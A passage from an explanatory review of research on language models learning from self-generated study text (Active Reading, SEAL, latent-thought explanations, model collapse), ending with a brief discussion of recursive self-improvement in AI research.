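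They compared this version with simpler methods, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One test had 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and the other was about companies' financial reports. Each method that involved rewriting produced about 4 billion words:

| What the model trained on | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
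| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Nothing new, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right document. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, it did much worse than the untrained model with the document. Active Reading seems to work better than the simpler methods because the text it produces is more varied. The question-and-answer text covered slightly more of the test answers but was more repetitive.

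One of their results is especially encouraging for a self-improving loop. The model scored 66.3 percent after training on text it had written, but only 62.3 percent after training on text by a model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model also learned more from its own text, scoring 77.1 percent compared with 71.5 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from material close to what it already understands, which would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that surprising facts do more damage to a model's other knowledge. If the result holds more widely, a model won't need a stronger one to write its study material.

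When Lin and colleagues added study text for 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model's score on the original questions fell sharply, although the collection still covered less than 2 percent of Wikipedia. They fixed this by making each training step change the model much more and by mixing in a lot of ordinary web text. They don't know why the web text helped the model learn facts that the text didn't contain.

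Applying the method to all 6 million articles produced a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 percent on a broader test of obscure facts, up from 7.3 percent. A version of Llama about 50 times larger scored 17.1 percent. Scores rose much less on two tests of better-known facts, from 29.0 to 31.2 percent and from 64.3 to 68.5 percent.

This took 8 trillion tokens of training, including the web text, which is more than half of the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues give for the entire training of leading open models. Lin and colleagues also stopped after one round. They could have used WikiExpert to write study text for new documents and checked whether a model learned more from that text than from text written by the original Llama.

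### Practice at taking notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, did run a second round. Their method, SEAL, trains a model to write notes that it can learn from. They used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and short passages from SQuAD, a reading test with questions written by people. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote five sets of notes on each of 50 passages, listing things that follow from the passage.
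2. For each set, a copy of the model trained on the notes and answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers did this three times per set and averaged the scores.
3. They kept the best set for each passage and trained the original model to write notes like those.

The copies that had studied the passages were not used again, so the model carried a reading skill into the next round but not the knowledge the copies had gained.

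To measure the skill, the researchers had the model write notes on 200 new passages, train on them one passage at a time, and answer 974 questions. It scored 33.5 percent when it trained only on the passages themselves. They tried five different instructions for writing the notes:

| Instruction | Before practice | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what follows from the passage | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
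| Write a long list | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Write questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

After two rounds with the first instruction, the model learned slightly more from its own notes than from those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model whose notes gave 46.3 percent. The model really did get better at learning from text, and the test passages were new.

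However, the gains shrank quickly, from an average of 5.0 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second. If each later round added 38 percent as much as the one before, the scores would level off about 8 points above where they started. This is a rough estimate, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. But Zweiger and colleagues also report diminishing returns after the second round, and they think the model had quickly settled on a style of notes that is easy to learn from.

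The model may have learned little more than to write longer and clearer notes. Asking for a long list gave a score of 49.3 percent with no practice, which is better than the score after two rounds of practice with the first instruction.

Practice also helped less when the model had to learn all 200 passages together, raising its score from 41.0 to 43.8 percent, a gain of 2.8 points instead of 7.3. When the model studied passages one after another and kept the changes from each, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. A system that learns from a whole library would have both problems.

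SEAL also needed questions written by people to determine which notes were best. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it has the passage in its prompt. But if the model misread the passage, its notes, questions and answers might all contain the same mistake, and its wrong answers would be marked correct.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends SEAL, using the newer Qwen3-8B. In principle, its method lets a model change itself with any program it can write, including one that collects new data or alters the software around it. But in the experiments, the model could choose only its training text and settings, and a fixed procedure handled the other steps.

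### Filling in what the author left out

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) address a problem Lenat found in encyclopedias, that writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Before each passage of a web page, their model inserts the background knowledge and reasoning the writer seems to have relied on. For example, if the writer of a statistics page says only that a step is necessary, the model adds an explanation of why. It then trains on the page and the explanations together.

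GPT-4o-mini first wrote the explanations for 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. After training on the pages with these explanations, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, solved 25.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH. It solved 5.7 percent after training on the same pages without explanations, and 11.2 percent after training on about 17 times as many different pages. But GPT-4o-mini was much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so some of this improvement must have come from learning from a stronger model.

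In the next experiment, TinyLlama took over most of the writing. GPT-4o-mini supplied explanations for 240 million tokens to get it started. TinyLlama then wrote explanations for a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens, four for each passage. A program chose one of the four at random, in proportion to its weight:

weight = (probability of the explanation and the passage together) ÷ (probability that the model would write this explanation after seeing the passage)

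Suppose the first of two explanations has a joint probability with the passage of 0.002, and the model would write it 10 percent of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives it a weight of 0.02. The second explanation has a joint probability of 0.003, but the model would write it 30 percent of the time, so its weight is 0.01. The program is therefore twice as likely to choose the first. Real probabilities are far smaller, but only their ratios matter. In general, this weighting favours simple explanations that make the author's next words easier to predict.

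This gives the system some of the outside information that NELL and the earlier extractors lacked. The program scores explanations by how well they fit text that a person wrote, not just by whether they agree with the model's other writing. The check is imperfect because a false explanation can also make the next sentence easy to predict.

In each round, a fresh copy of TinyLlama trained on the same pages with the latest explanations, then wrote the explanations for the next round. Since the pages and the starting model never changed, any improvement probably came from better explanations. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and levelled off in the fourth. When Ruan and colleagues gave each version extra training on similar problems before the test, scores still rose in the fourth round. In preliminary tests, smaller models had levelled off after two rounds.

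However, scores on a set of simpler word problems fell from round to round, although they stayed above those of models trained without explanations. The decline disappeared after extra training on such problems. Ruan and colleagues think that training on so much mathematical text may have made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

Finally, they gave the model new pages in each of four rounds. They compared having the latest version of the model write the explanations with having an earlier version continue to write them. Models learned more from the latest version's explanations, and the difference grew in later rounds.

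This comes close to the two-copy test for compounding. Both models read the same new pages, and the one with the more practised writer learned more from them. The result is better evidence of a self-reinforcing loop than anything from Cyc or NELL, because nobody corrected the explanations or changed the software between rounds. However, Ruan and colleagues measured skill in mathematics and the ability to predict text, not how many facts the model had learned. TinyLlama was also a very weak model. A leading model may already fill in most of the missing steps as it reads, so writing them down might help it less.

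### Gains from each round

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) applies a related idea to a model's initial training. A model learns how pairs of related documents differ, uses this to write new documents from existing ones, and trains on both. The method needs no stronger model, but it also runs for only one round.

The table compares the methods. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable, because the tests differ so much:

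| Method | Rounds | Gain per round | Outside help with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 16.7 points | GPT-4 wrote the study text |
| Active Reading (Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 58.8 points on Wikipedia questions | No stronger model |
| SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) | 2 | 5.0 points, then 1.9, averaged over five instructions | People wrote the questions, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers |
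| Latent thoughts (Ruan and colleagues) | 4 | Gains for three rounds, then little or none without extra training | GPT-4o-mini wrote the first explanations |
| *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | 1 | Better than repeating the original documents | No stronger model |

The largest gains came from single rounds, in which a model studied a document properly for the first time. When researchers ran several rounds, the gains shrank. This looks more like a model learning a useful study technique than like a process in which each round of learning speeds up the next.

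### Model collapse

For a while, many researchers expected repeated training on synthetic text to make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. They found what they called model collapse: later models got worse at predicting real text, and rare content tended to disappear first.

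Rare facts can disappear even if each model imitates its training text perfectly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact. A model trained on the thousand documents writes a thousand new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fact. On average, one of them will, but there is a 37 percent chance that none will, and then the next model cannot learn the fact. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent. In the chain-reaction model, mentions of the fact multiply with a k of exactly 1, but most rare facts still disappear by chance.

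This requires each model to learn only from the previous model's output. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments, the decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that people don't normally throw away old data when they produce new data. They compared replacing the training data in every round with adding to it. For a simple statistical model whose error after the first round is E, they showed that the error after n rounds is:

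replacing the data: E × n
adding to the data: at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times E if new data replace the old, and at most about 1.55 times E if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times E, however many rounds follow. The paper's experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

This is a good answer to the claim that synthetic text must ruin a model, but it doesn't show that repeated rounds make a model better. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can eventually stop a model from benefiting from more data. Part of the disagreement is now about the word "collapse", which some researchers use only for errors that keep growing and others also use for progress that stops too early.

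All the study methods in this section start from real documents, which protects them from the simplest kind of collapse. If one round's notes omit a rare fact, the model can still find it in the original. Ruan and colleagues suggest that starting from real text may avoid collapse, but they warn that repeatedly training a model on its own writing could still amplify its biases.

False statements may be a greater danger than lost information. Yang and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's study text by hand and found no factual errors, but they expected more made-up statements with difficult material such as research papers. If a model trained on its own false statements and then used them to interpret the next document, errors could build up as they did in NELL.

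### Using knowledge to improve the method

A system could also use what it has read to do AI research and improve how it or its successors learn. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, treat this as a growing area of research alongside training on self-written data. For example, a model that had read thousands of machine learning papers might invent a better study method than EntiGraph, which every later model could use. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code themselves to using agents that can write and edit entire files. But faster programming may not speed up research equally, because research also needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight other economists use simple models to study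 how AI could speed up AI research. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, that they want to know whether to expect progress to accelerate. As in Ord's model, the loop could slow down if ideas get harder to find. But if laboratories copy one another's discoveries, the loop might sustain itself across the whole field even if it couldn't in any single laboratory. Such a loop could greatly speed up learning from text, but it would depend on experiments as well as reading, so its success wouldn't show that the gains from reading alone compound.
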